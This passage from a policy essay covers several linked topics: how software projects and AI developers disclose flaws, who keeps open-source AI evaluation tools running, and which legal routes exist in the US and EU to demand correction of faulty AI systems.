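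Since 26 October, the team has handled vulnerabilities of LOW and MEDIUM severity in public from the start, and only more severe ones in private. More than 90% of recent submissions fall below HIGH. Stenberg does not expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hopes outsiders will share it, for instance by judging whether a report is real or checking a proposed fix. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor vulnerabilities. In terms of the calculation above, the team shares when *L* is small and keeps quiet when it is large.

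### Does secrecy still matter?

Filippo Valsorda, a former head of security for the programming language Go, goes further. A maintainer may ignore an ordinary bug report, but used to owe the sender of a vulnerability report a quick reply and public credit. In return, the maintainer received a rare insight and enough secrecy to prepare a fix. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that AI has undermined both halves of this bargain:

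- AI models are now as good as almost any security researcher at finding vulnerabilities, and maintainers can run the models themselves, so the insight is no longer scarce.
- Attackers can run them too, so keeping a report secret protects users much less.
- The scarce thing is the ability to tell which findings are real. A stranger's report does not help with that, because a maintainer can trust it no more than the output of a model.

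Valsorda suspects attackers have the same difficulty with triage. A few days before writing this, he had thought curl's July pause went too far, but he could no longer find an argument that incoming reports were the best use of maintainers' time.

In the calculation's terms, Valsorda is saying that *r* is now close to one. Events at PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other website systems, allow a partial test of this. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical vulnerabilities, which the press nicknamed PHP2Shell, after word of them leaked.

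Valsorda's account of discovery holds up well. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that on 11 August a researcher at the security firm Calif and a team at OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. Calif was working in an OpenAI programme, so the two may have used similar tools, but attackers can use such tools too. Duplicate reports add little as discoveries, since one good finder would have been enough. However, they give maintainers reason to think an attacker may be about to find the same problem.

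PHP also had a heavy triage burden. From July to mid-October, its security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

Difficulty in choosing a repair delayed this fix more than triage did. A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of one of the two problems in 2024. The team devised several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking other people's software. The team made decisions by consensus, could not agree, and knew of no way to exploit the problem, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation called the delay a structural failure and blamed the team's decision-making process and lack of resources. In terms of oversight capacity, the team had the information but was short of expert hours and lacked a workable way to exercise its authority.

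The evidence on secrecy is mixed. The vulnerabilities' identification numbers began to circulate on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and PHP brought the fixes forward to the 21st. Amazon later found signs of attempted attacks from 17 October, three days before the leak (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Either someone had let the secret out earlier or attackers had found the vulnerabilities themselves, so a few people already knew about them despite the secrecy.

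Secrecy seems to have kept the flaw from most attackers, though some exploited it before the patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity did not begin until shortly after the fixes came out. If most attackers had already known about the flaw, publication should not have made so much difference.

The mass break-ins that people feared did not follow. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. A week later, one security firm had counted at least six successful attacks, and another alleged that a Chinese group had broken into servers linked to the US government (Greig, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*).

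This supports Valsorda less than it seems to, because the leak gave attackers only about a day before the fixes appeared, and experts told Greig that most of the published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. A leak a month earlier, or one involving a vulnerability that was easier to exploit, could have done much more damage.

Valsorda is therefore probably right that finding vulnerabilities has become easy while checking them has not. His case against secrecy is convincing for minor problems, but for the most serious ones even a few weeks' head start over most attackers is worth having. That head start will shrink as AI improves. Anil Madhavapeddy expects AI agents to turn public clues about a vulnerability into working attacks, and concludes that projects must repair and release faster, as summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*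 (2026). PHP is not yet fast enough. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another PHP vulnerability became public two days after the October fixes, and that the maintainers were still preparing the repair on 19 November.

### How flaws in AI models differ

curl and PHP are ordinary programs, and flaws in AI models are harder to handle at almost every step. Triage begins with deciding whether there is a flaw at all. Programmers may argue about how serious a crash is, but seldom about whether it happened. If a chatbot gives a 15-year-old detailed dieting advice, one company may see a flaw and another a helpful answer. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable behaviour, which others may dispute.

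The next difficulty is reproducing the flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact model and version, and whether the finder used it through a website, another company's product or a direct connection. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Even with all the details, a model can answer the same question differently each time. If it gives a dangerous answer in 2% of attempts, someone who tries 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may reject a valid report. They would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once.

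AI flaws are also harder to repair than ordinary software bugs. A programmer can often fix a bug by correcting a few lines of code, then check the fix by running a test that used to fail. No particular line of code produces a model's bad answer, so the developer has to retrain the model or add a filter. Either can block harmless requests or miss a reworded version of the harmful one. Checking the fix also takes more work, because testers may need thousands of attempts to be confident that the dangerous answer has almost disappeared.

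Repairs to an AI model can be easier to distribute, though. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once, whereas a PHP repair reaches a website only when its owner updates. Knowledge of a flaw in the company's model stops being rival once the model is repaired. If the developer has published the model's weights, the knowledge stays rival for as long as people run the copies, because nobody can recall them and attackers can still use the flaw. Waiting for a complete repair before disclosing the flaw could therefore mean never disclosing it. It may then be best to warn the organisations that use the model, so that they can add their own safeguards.

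Many AI flaws are no use to an attacker. If the benefits agency's system misreads seasonal workers' income and underpays them, nobody can exploit the flaw, but every seasonal worker who hears of it has a reason to check their payments. Here *L* is zero from the start, and the agency has no security reason to delay publication. A fault that overpays people who fill in a form in a certain way is different, because others could copy them. An agency could use FLARE-AI's question about bad intent to distinguish the two cases before deciding whether to keep a flaw secret.

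## Who maintains the free tools used to audit and evaluate AI?

To show that a model gives a dangerous answer in 2% of attempts, testers need software that asks it the same question thousands of times and scores the replies. Much of this software is free. An evaluation is a set of tasks for a model, together with the code that presents them and scores the results. Researchers often publish evaluations as open source, meaning anyone may copy, use and change them.

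Open-source evaluations, like the benefits agency's published audit, look like pure public goods because anyone can copy them. But their upkeep is rival, because a maintainer who spends time on one bug report, proposed change or new model has less time for the others.

Evaluations can also break without anyone editing them, because AI companies retire old models and change the interfaces that evaluations use to send them questions. This is a risk for HELM, a well-known collection of tests from Stanford University. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Volunteers still fix significant bugs when they have time, but they will not add new features or add new evaluations to its leaderboards. The core software will probably work for a long time, but individual tests may fail one by one. HELM is still free to download, but it will become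 less useful unless somebody maintains it.

### Three tools

Inspect is a framework for building and running evaluations. The guide to *Inspect* names Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, as its developers, so British taxpayers pay for at least part of the work. The release history of the institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists 93 versions between 3 January and 26 September 2026, about one every three days, compared with 77 in the same part of 2025.

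Users of a free tool compete for its maintainers' attention. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, considered this drawback among others before it replaced its own framework with Inspect. Its *Apollo is adopting Inspect* notes that outside maintainers might not be able to prioritise the features Apollo needed. Inspect had 140 proposed changes and 47 new issues (bug reports and requests) in 30 days in early 2026, according to SourcePulse's *inspect_ai by UKGovernmentBEIS*.

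The research group EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which includes more than 60 academic tests. Dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, use it internally, according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026). *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists 59 changes in version 0.4.12, from 35 people. Only nine of them had contributed before, and one of those nine wrote ten of the changes. The software's credited authors include people at Carnegie Mellon University, IBM and Mistral AI, so employers other than EleutherAI probably pay for some of the work.

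AI Fairness 360 checks whether a dataset or model treats groups of people differently. IBM created it. LF AI, part of the Linux Foundation, says IBM moved the tool there in July 2020. The software index Ecosyste.ms recorded 74 people who had contributed code, one of whom made about two-fifths of the changes. As of May 2025, nobody had changed the code since December 2024, and the instructions listed no version of the Python programming language newer than 3.11, which came out in 2022.

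| | Inspect | Evaluation Harness | AI Fairness 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks after it | UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs | EleutherAI | LF AI, previously IBM |
| Activity | 93 releases, January to September 2026 | 59 changes in the May 2026 release | No changes to the code from December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Open issues | Ecosyste.ms: 75 in August 2025 | Ecosyste.ms: 628 in September 2025 | 207 in May 2025 |

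The counts of open issues are over a year old and include proposed changes awaiting a decision. Popular tools attract more reports, so a long list doesn't prove neglect. The harness's maintainers were still releasing new versions, even though it had three times as many open issues as AI Fairness 360.

Some of the harness's bugs could have misled anyone who relied on the scores. The May release fixed a reading test that left out the question, a science test that corrupted answers containing brackets, and a median function that returned an arbitrary score. One newcomer wrote 13 of the release's 59 changes, including the fixes to the reading test and the median function. Openness therefore helps people maintain the harness as well as use it, though someone still had to check whether each fix was correct.

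### How Inspect Evals ran short of reviewers

The London non-profit Arcadia Impact maintained Inspect Evals, a separate library of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, under a contract with the UK AI Security Institute. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact's funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, estimated that the project needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time to meet its response targets, such as answering a proposed change within three days, but would have fewer than 45. Arcadia Impact had asked the institute to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. It received funding for 1.2, partly because the budget now had to cover value-added tax.

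The appeal named the research organisation RAND, METR and the American government's AI testing centre among the library's users, but mentioned a contract only with the British institute. It sought $50,000, which individual grant-makers supplied. Two of them, Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a larger funder should take over. Free-riding by the library's other users could help explain the shortfall.

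Spending less on maintenance can create more work for users than it saves maintainers. Some users told Arcadia Impact that they didn't trust the library's versions of evaluations and ran their own checks. If 20 organisations each spend ten hours checking the same evaluation, they spend 200 hours on work that one maintainer might do for all of them in 20 hours.

Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe what those checks involved for Inspect Evals:

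1. Contributors run leading models on the evaluation and compare the scores with published ones. To save money, they often use only 10% to 20% of the questions, or spend at most $100.
2. If the scores differ by more than 5%, someone investigates. This is fairly common, because researchers often don't publish their exact settings.
3. Someone reads the logs to make sure that a model or a person could complete the tasks, and that a faulty tool isn't making the model fail.
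4. When the code changes, someone has to repeat the manual tests.

By spring 2026 the library had more than 120 evaluations, and SourcePulse's *inspect_evals by UKGovernmentBEIS* counted 115 proposed changes in 30 days. Reviewing them at an hour each would take about 70% of a full-time engineer's month, although the maintainers probably proposed some of them themselves.

The Inspect Evals library stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026. Its *About the Register* page explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package had become unsustainable. Authors now keep their evaluations in their own repositories and apply for a listing, and most quality checks inform users without blocking a submission. By November, the maintainers, now at a non-profit called Generality Labs, accepted changes only from people they had approved in advance, according to the page for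 the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it.

The evaluations are still a public good, but review of proposed changes has become a club good, as review of security reports did during curl's pause in July. Inspect Evals' maintainers have protected their time, but a newcomer now needs approval before sending them 13 repairs.

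The new register also makes each evaluation depend on its author continuing to maintain it. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, examined about 60 open-source tools for detecting or reducing bias in AI and found that 53% of the projects became inactive within three years. Projects with ties to industry or other non-academic organisations were maintained most consistently. The percentage is approximate because a model trained on other software projects classified them as active or inactive, and some inactive tools may be finished and need few changes. But evaluations that depend on AI companies' interfaces need updating when those interfaces change. If authors abandon evaluations at a similar rate, about half of today's listings could be without a maintainer by 2029.

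### More code to review

In 2026, six authors writing for the Technology Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, described the same pressure across open source. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports their argument that AI has made it easy to write and submit code, some of it poor, but a project's trusted contributors still have to decide what to accept. The six authors accept that quality may improve as models do, but expect that people will still have to assess the extra code.

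Funding is uneven across open-source foundations. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. But a well-funded parent organisation doesn't guarantee that maintainers will have time for a project. AI Fairness 360 belongs to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, and its code still went months without a change.

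The ACM authors acknowledge that figures for AI's effect on open source as a whole are hard to collect, because each project governs itself. *AI-assisted programming may decrease the productivity of experienced developers* provides some evidence from open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Output rose, but experienced developers had to review and rework more of other people's code. Copilot was much weaker than today's agents, so both the quality and quantity of contributions may have increased since.

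### Can AI do the maintenance?

AI agents can now do much of the maintenance too, such as updating a connection to a company's model, writing tests and sorting bug reports. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, some to programs with millions of lines of code. In ACS's *The Australians fighting AI slop in open source code*, the maintainer Michael Neale describes "fighting fire with fire" and expects that whenever a coding tool worsens the flood of AI slop, other AI tools will catch up and help maintainers cope.

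Inspect Evals has adopted part of this approach. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* recommends using coding agents, and an AI system gives each proposed change a first review. Agents record anything they are unsure of in a separate file for a person to check. But a person must review and test all AI-written code before submitting it, and must personally answer comments from human reviewers.

None of this evidence measures how many hours maintainers save. Google's count, for example, leaves out the time projects spent checking the 72 fixes. If AI halves the time each review takes but triples the number of proposed changes, maintainers spend 50% more time reviewing.

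Agents are most useful where a test can show whether they succeeded, such as whether a repaired connection reaches the model. Repairing the reading test that left out its question is harder to judge, because the repair can change every model's score and make old and new results difficult to compare. Inspect Evals asks contributors to give an evaluation a new version number when a change could have this effect. Deciding which results to keep depends partly on what users need, and the ACM paper leaves such decisions to people.

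In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, the programmer spf13 accepts that AI can credibly review code, write patches and sort issues, but worries about losing the trust between maintainers and contributors and the judgement that people gain from doing the work. Evaluations also need to be independent, so if an AI company's model repairs a test that the company's next model will take, someone outside the company should check the repair.

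### Tests that wear out

Even a perfectly maintained evaluation can stop measuring anything useful if its questions and answers get into a model's training data, because the model may recall answers it couldn't have worked out. This is called contamination, and it is a second form of rivalry. People can read a test without harming it, but a developer who trains a model on it, even by accident, makes it less useful to everyone who wants to judge that model.

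Researchers can measure the effect by writing new questions. In 2024, a team at the data company Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both.

Software can also search training data for test questions, if its maintainers keep the search working. The harness's May release fixed the setting for this search in two tests, where it had pointed to text that didn't exist.

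A test can also become saturated, which means that the best models score so highly that it hardly separates them. This is closer to obsolescence than to rivalry, because it happens even if nobody misuses the test. Leading models have answered more than 95% of GSM8K's 1,319 problems correctly since 2024. Suppose that model A scores 96% and model B scores 97%. Abbas and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in such a comparison:

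SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, here about 0.54 and 0.47 percentage points, so SE is about 0.72. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 × SE, or −0.4 to 2.4 points, so B may be better than A or slightly worse. Comparing the models question by question usually narrows the range, but there are few wrong answers left to compare.

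### Keeping the questions private

Test-makers can slow contamination by keeping their questions private, which turns the test into a club good. Outsiders then can't check the test for mistakes, which is also a problem with vetted access to platforms' data. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score 95%, and people may mistake the missing points for a weakness in the model. If the test and its code had been secret, no outsider could have found the harness's missing question.

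Private tests also make more work for maintainers. Abbas and colleagues report that researchers restrict access in different ways, which made it hard for Inspect Evals to get results on private tests. They propose one trusted procedure for everyone. Private tests aren't fully secret when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because testers have to send the questions there. The developer may promise not to train on them, but testers can't easily check.

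A partial solution is to publish some of the questions and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then check the published ones for errors and see how the test works. If the two sets are equally hard and a model scores 90% on the public questions but 80% on the private ones, a likely cause is that the public questions were in its training data.

An independent reviewer could also check a random sample of the private questions. If a sample of 100 contains no mistakes, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the questions are faulty. But models will eventually score close to the maximum on a private test too, and then someone has to write a new one.

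## Who has the legal right to demand correction?

Suppose a researcher uses free evaluation software to show that a benefits agency's AI system misreads seasonal workers' income. Anyone can read the finding, but the researcher usually can't legally force the agency to act on it, because the errors didn't harm the researcher. A seasonal worker whose claim the agency refused can appeal and perhaps go to court.

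Standing is a person's entitlement to bring a particular complaint to court, and it usually depends on how the problem has affected them. A private right of action is a law's permission for individuals to sue someone who breaks it. If a law gives no such permission, enforcement is up to a public authority, such as a regulator or a state's attorney general. To sue in an American federal court, a person needs both standing and a right of action, and many people have only one of them.

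### A wrong label that nobody saw

In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit agency TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. He sued under a federal law that requires credit agencies to take reasonable care over accuracy and lets individuals take them to court. A jury awarded the group more than $60 million.

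In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of them had no standing on this main claim. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims* explains that a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury, "real" and not "abstract", that the defendant's conduct caused and a court can remedy. TransUnion had sent reports containing the alert to other businesses for 1,853 of the 8,185 people, and the Court compared the harm to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to any potential creditor during the months the case covered. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the Court considered a mere risk of future harm insufficient.

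The same reasoning would apply to a faulty AI score that nobody has used. Suppose a company scores tenants on how likely they are to pay their rent, and a fault gives 8,000 reliable tenants a bad score. Landlords have turned down 2,000 of them because of it. Those 2,000 could seek damages in federal court if a law gives them a right of action. The other 6,000 probably could not, even though the next landlord to check their scores may turn them down too. The Court left open the possibility of an order to prevent imminent and substantial harm, but a tenant would first have to find out that the score existed.

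If the 2,000 tenants win and the company repairs its model, all 8,000 get a fair score. But damages of $1,000 per tenant would total $2 million for the 2,000 instead of $8 million for all 8,000, so the company has less reason to look for the fault before landlords start using the scores.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by three colleagues, argued in dissent that courts had historically let people sue over violations of their private rights without requiring them to show further injury. The majority's rule applies only to federal courts. State courts can follow their own rules, which has made a large difference in Illinois.

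### Suing, or relying on an attorney general

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect people's fingerprints or face scans. Individuals can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. In 2019, the state's highest court held that they don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Two years later, a judge approved a $650 million settlement with Facebook over software that recognised faces in users' photos.

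In 2023, the same Illinois court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, for five years could claim for 2,500 violations, or $2.5 million in damages. In August 2024, the legislature kept the right to sue but limited people to one recovery for repeated collection by the same company using the same method, which reduces that employee's claim to $1,000.

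Colorado has chosen public enforcement for its AI law. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed its 2024 act on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers AI used in important decisions, such as whether to give someone a loan. If a faulty system refuses someone a loan, that person is clearly harmed but cannot sue under the new law. They have to rely on the attorney general to act or sue under another law.

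The attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement, so companies can't rely on it when they plan. People harmed by AI have reason to worry that the attorney general will keep the promise, because most faults in AI systems are accidents, like the benefits agency's unintended underpayment of seasonal workers.

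Public enforcement can also stop altogether. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier law in April 2026, and in October *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as suspended. The federal government is also pressuring the states. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that mentioned Colorado's former ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

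New York City's experience shows how much depends on the public enforcer's skill. Since 2023, the city has required employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). A state audit in December 2025 found that the responsible city agency had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

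### More enforcers, more lawsuits

A private right of action adds enforcers whom the government doesn't have to pay. People who have been harmed have a reason to sue, and lawyers who take a share of the damages have a reason to look for more cases. Enforcement can continue even when an attorney general is short of staff or loses interest.

However, these enforcers use judges' time, and each additional case can delay everyone else's. Some of their cases will also be weak. If a $2 million claim has a 10% chance of success and would cost the company $400,000 to defend, fighting it costs $600,000 on average ($200,000 in expected damages plus the $400,000), so the company saves money by settling for anything less. A company with a sound AI system may therefore pay nearly as much as one with a faulty system, which weakens the reason to build a sound one.

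Private lawsuits can also conflict with a regulator's priorities. A regulator might want to start with a hospital system that endangers a few hundred patients, while a law firm would earn more from 10,000 employees with identical claims about their fingerprints. Companies that fear being sued may keep fewer records or tell the regulator less about their faults. The majority in *TransUnion* similarly argued that private plaintiffs are not accountable to the public and have no duty to pursue its interests.

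Most of these problems come from the size of the damages and the cost of defending a case, so lawmakers can reduce them without taking away the right to sue. Illinois did so when it stopped counting every scan as a separate violation. The New York audit suggests that relying on a single public office is risky, because violations can continue if that office misses them.

### The case against Workday

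Derek Mobley says more than 100 employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its AI tools discriminated by race, age and disability. American anti-discrimination laws let individuals sue, and losing a chance at a job is a concrete injury, so the parties have mainly disputed whether Workday is the right defendant and who can join the case.

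In the AI bias suit against it, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In June 2026, a ruling also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

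In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to bring their age claims as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. More than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs also want a class action, which can cover people who never signed up. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which quotes the court papers, reports that Workday asked Lin on 10 November 2026 to refuse the class action and break up the collective action. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. By then the case will be four years old, and no court will have decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

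### How group lawsuits save time, and when they don't

A group lawsuit saves court time by letting a court answer a shared question once. Suppose *n* people have claims, their shared questions take *c* hours of court time, and each person's own questions take *i* hours. Separate cases take *n*(*c* + *i*) hours, and a joint case takes *c* + *ni*. With 15,000 people, 100 hours for the shared questions and two hours for each person's own, separate cases would take 1.53 million hours, while a joint case would take 30,100.

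But most of these people would never sue alone, because a lawyer would cost more than they could expect to win. If only 200 sued separately, their cases would take 20,400 hours, which is 9,700 fewer than the joint case. Group lawsuits can therefore make a court busier, even though they take far less time per claim. The extra hours allow another 14,800 people to have their claims heard.

The time saved by a joint case depends on how much the claims have in common. Workday argues that the applicants are challenging three different features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built these features using different training data, and each customer decides which to switch on and how to set them up. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. If only two of the 102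 hours in each case concern shared questions, a joint case reduces the total hours by only about 2%.

Workday's argument is stronger for individual questions than for shared ones, because whether a particular person lost a particular job probably depends on the employer's settings. Experts could test once, for many applicants, whether a scoring model tends to favour younger ones. A judge could settle that shared question first and leave the individual ones for later, though an answer covering all 11,500 customers would still be hard to reach if their settings change the scores.

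Applicants also have trouble proving that they belong to the collective. They must show that they were "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI, and Workday says there is no evidence that it scored them. An applicant sees only a rejection email, while Workday and its customers hold the records. Applicants may be unable to use their right to sue without those records, which the companies can withhold.

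Standing is another obstacle. Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III Standing* (2021) explains that after *TransUnion*, every member of a class must have standing to recover damages, which makes class actions harder to bring. Many companies also use contracts that require customers or employees to settle disputes individually before a private arbitrator, and the Supreme Court has generally enforced such terms since 2011. If Lin breaks up the Workday collective, its members will have to sue individually, and many will probably give up.

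### Complaints and explanations in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, lets far more people complain but gives them less control over what happens next. Under Article 85 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*), anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it. The researcher who found the fault in the benefits system could complain without having been harmed.

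The authority has to take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. By contrast, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people can go to court if the authority ignores their complaint. Fines don't compensate anyone either. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, can fine companies, but the money goes into the EU's budget under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

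The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation of decisions that rest on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess claims for essential benefits. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. That could help a seasonal worker find out that the problem lay in how the system read their income.

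The 2026 amendment did not postpone either article. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. But the amendment postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems of this kind, including those that define which systems count as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. Until then, people have no legal basis for a complaint that an employer has broken the postponed rules, although they can already complain about banned practices and about chatbots that don't disclose that they are AI.

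The right to an explanation exists in law, but people will probably have difficulty enforcing it before the end of 2027, because a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. A benefits claimant whose case is handled by an old system may therefore have to wait until 2030 to enforce the right.

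In the meantime, some people can use the GDPR. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, describes the case of an Austrian woman who couldn't get a phone contract because an algorithm had judged her financially unreliable. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system reached its result, although the company had cited trade secrets. The GDPR right covers automated decisions, while Article 86 also covers decisions an official bases on an AI system's output.

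BEUC wants official guidelines to connect the two articles, so that people first get an explanation and then use it to complain. This would probably also save authorities time, because more complaints would identify the likely fault.

### Consumer bodies and product liability

In the EU, approved organisations can also sue on behalf of consumers. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws they can enforce this way (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 110*). The amendment brought this article into effect on 27 July 2026, six days earlier than planned. An organisation can ask a court to stop a practice without proving that any consumer has lost money, so it doesn't face the problem that the 6,332 people in *TransUnion* did. It can also seek compensation for a group, though countries differ on whether people must sign up first.

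This arrangement suits faults in shared systems, since one organisation can win a correction that protects everyone. It also limits weak claims, because governments approve the organisations and the losing side generally pays the winner's costs. But the organisations need enough money to risk losing, and they can sue only businesses, on behalf of consumers. A lawsuit like the one against Workday would probably not qualify, because a job applicant isn't acting as a consumer. Benefits claimants couldn't use this route against a benefits agency either, because the agency isn't a business.

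The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, gives individuals a stronger right over a narrower range of harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If AI software recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, an injured patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The patient normally has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it, as long as it seems likely.

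The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December, and it doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. A seasonal worker who loses €3,000 because an AI system misread their income can't claim under it, even if the fault is clear. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove other claims over harm caused by AI.

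## Can an industry oversee itself as a club?

Many people harmed by a faulty AI system have no right to sue, and public enforcers can be slow or lack the necessary skills. Some industries have offered to do part of the checking themselves, usually through a self-regulatory organisation, a body whose members set and enforce their own rules. Members pay fees, accept the rules and agree to be inspected. In return they get benefits that outsiders don't, such as a licence, a good reputation or early warning of problems at other companies.

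### What members get, and why clubs fail

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applies club theory to programmes in which companies promise to do more for the environment than the law requires. Some customers would reward a cleaner company but can't tell which companies are cleaner. A programme gives its members a label that these customers can look for. The label is a club good because only members can use it, and one member's use doesn't make it less useful to the others. Members earn the label by producing a public good, such as cleaner air, whereas Buchanan's swimmers pay for a pool they use themselves.

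Such a club can fail because too few companies join. Suppose an industry has 100 companies. If the rules require each member to cut its emissions by 10 tonnes and 80 join, emissions fall by 800 tonnes. If the rules require 40 tonnes and only 15 join, emissions fall by 600 tonnes. A 20-tonne requirement that attracts 50 companies cuts emissions the most, by 1,000 tonnes. Potoski and Prakash add that a bigger club makes the label better known, but a label that every company has doesn't help customers choose.

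A club can also fail because members shirk by using the label without following the rules. Suppose a company saves €1 million by ignoring the rules, and membership is worth €5 million to it. Shirking pays if the chance of being caught and expelled is below 20%. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, disclosure and penalties as remedies. They also point out that some companies, especially small ones, break the rules because they lack the skills to follow them, so training may help them more than punishment.

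Clubs can change what companies do. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that adopting ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved their compliance with government regulations. But an industry may start a club to persuade politicians that no new law is needed. Potoski and Prakash accept this, but argue that a club's effect on its members' behaviour matters more than its founders' motives.

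### Nuclear plants with a shared stake

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. They had good reason to worry about one another's plants, because an accident at one could turn the public against all of them. Under federal law, the owner of every reactor can also be charged more than $150 million per reactor to help pay for a serious accident at any other. Membership is voluntary, but Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, and that insurers refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

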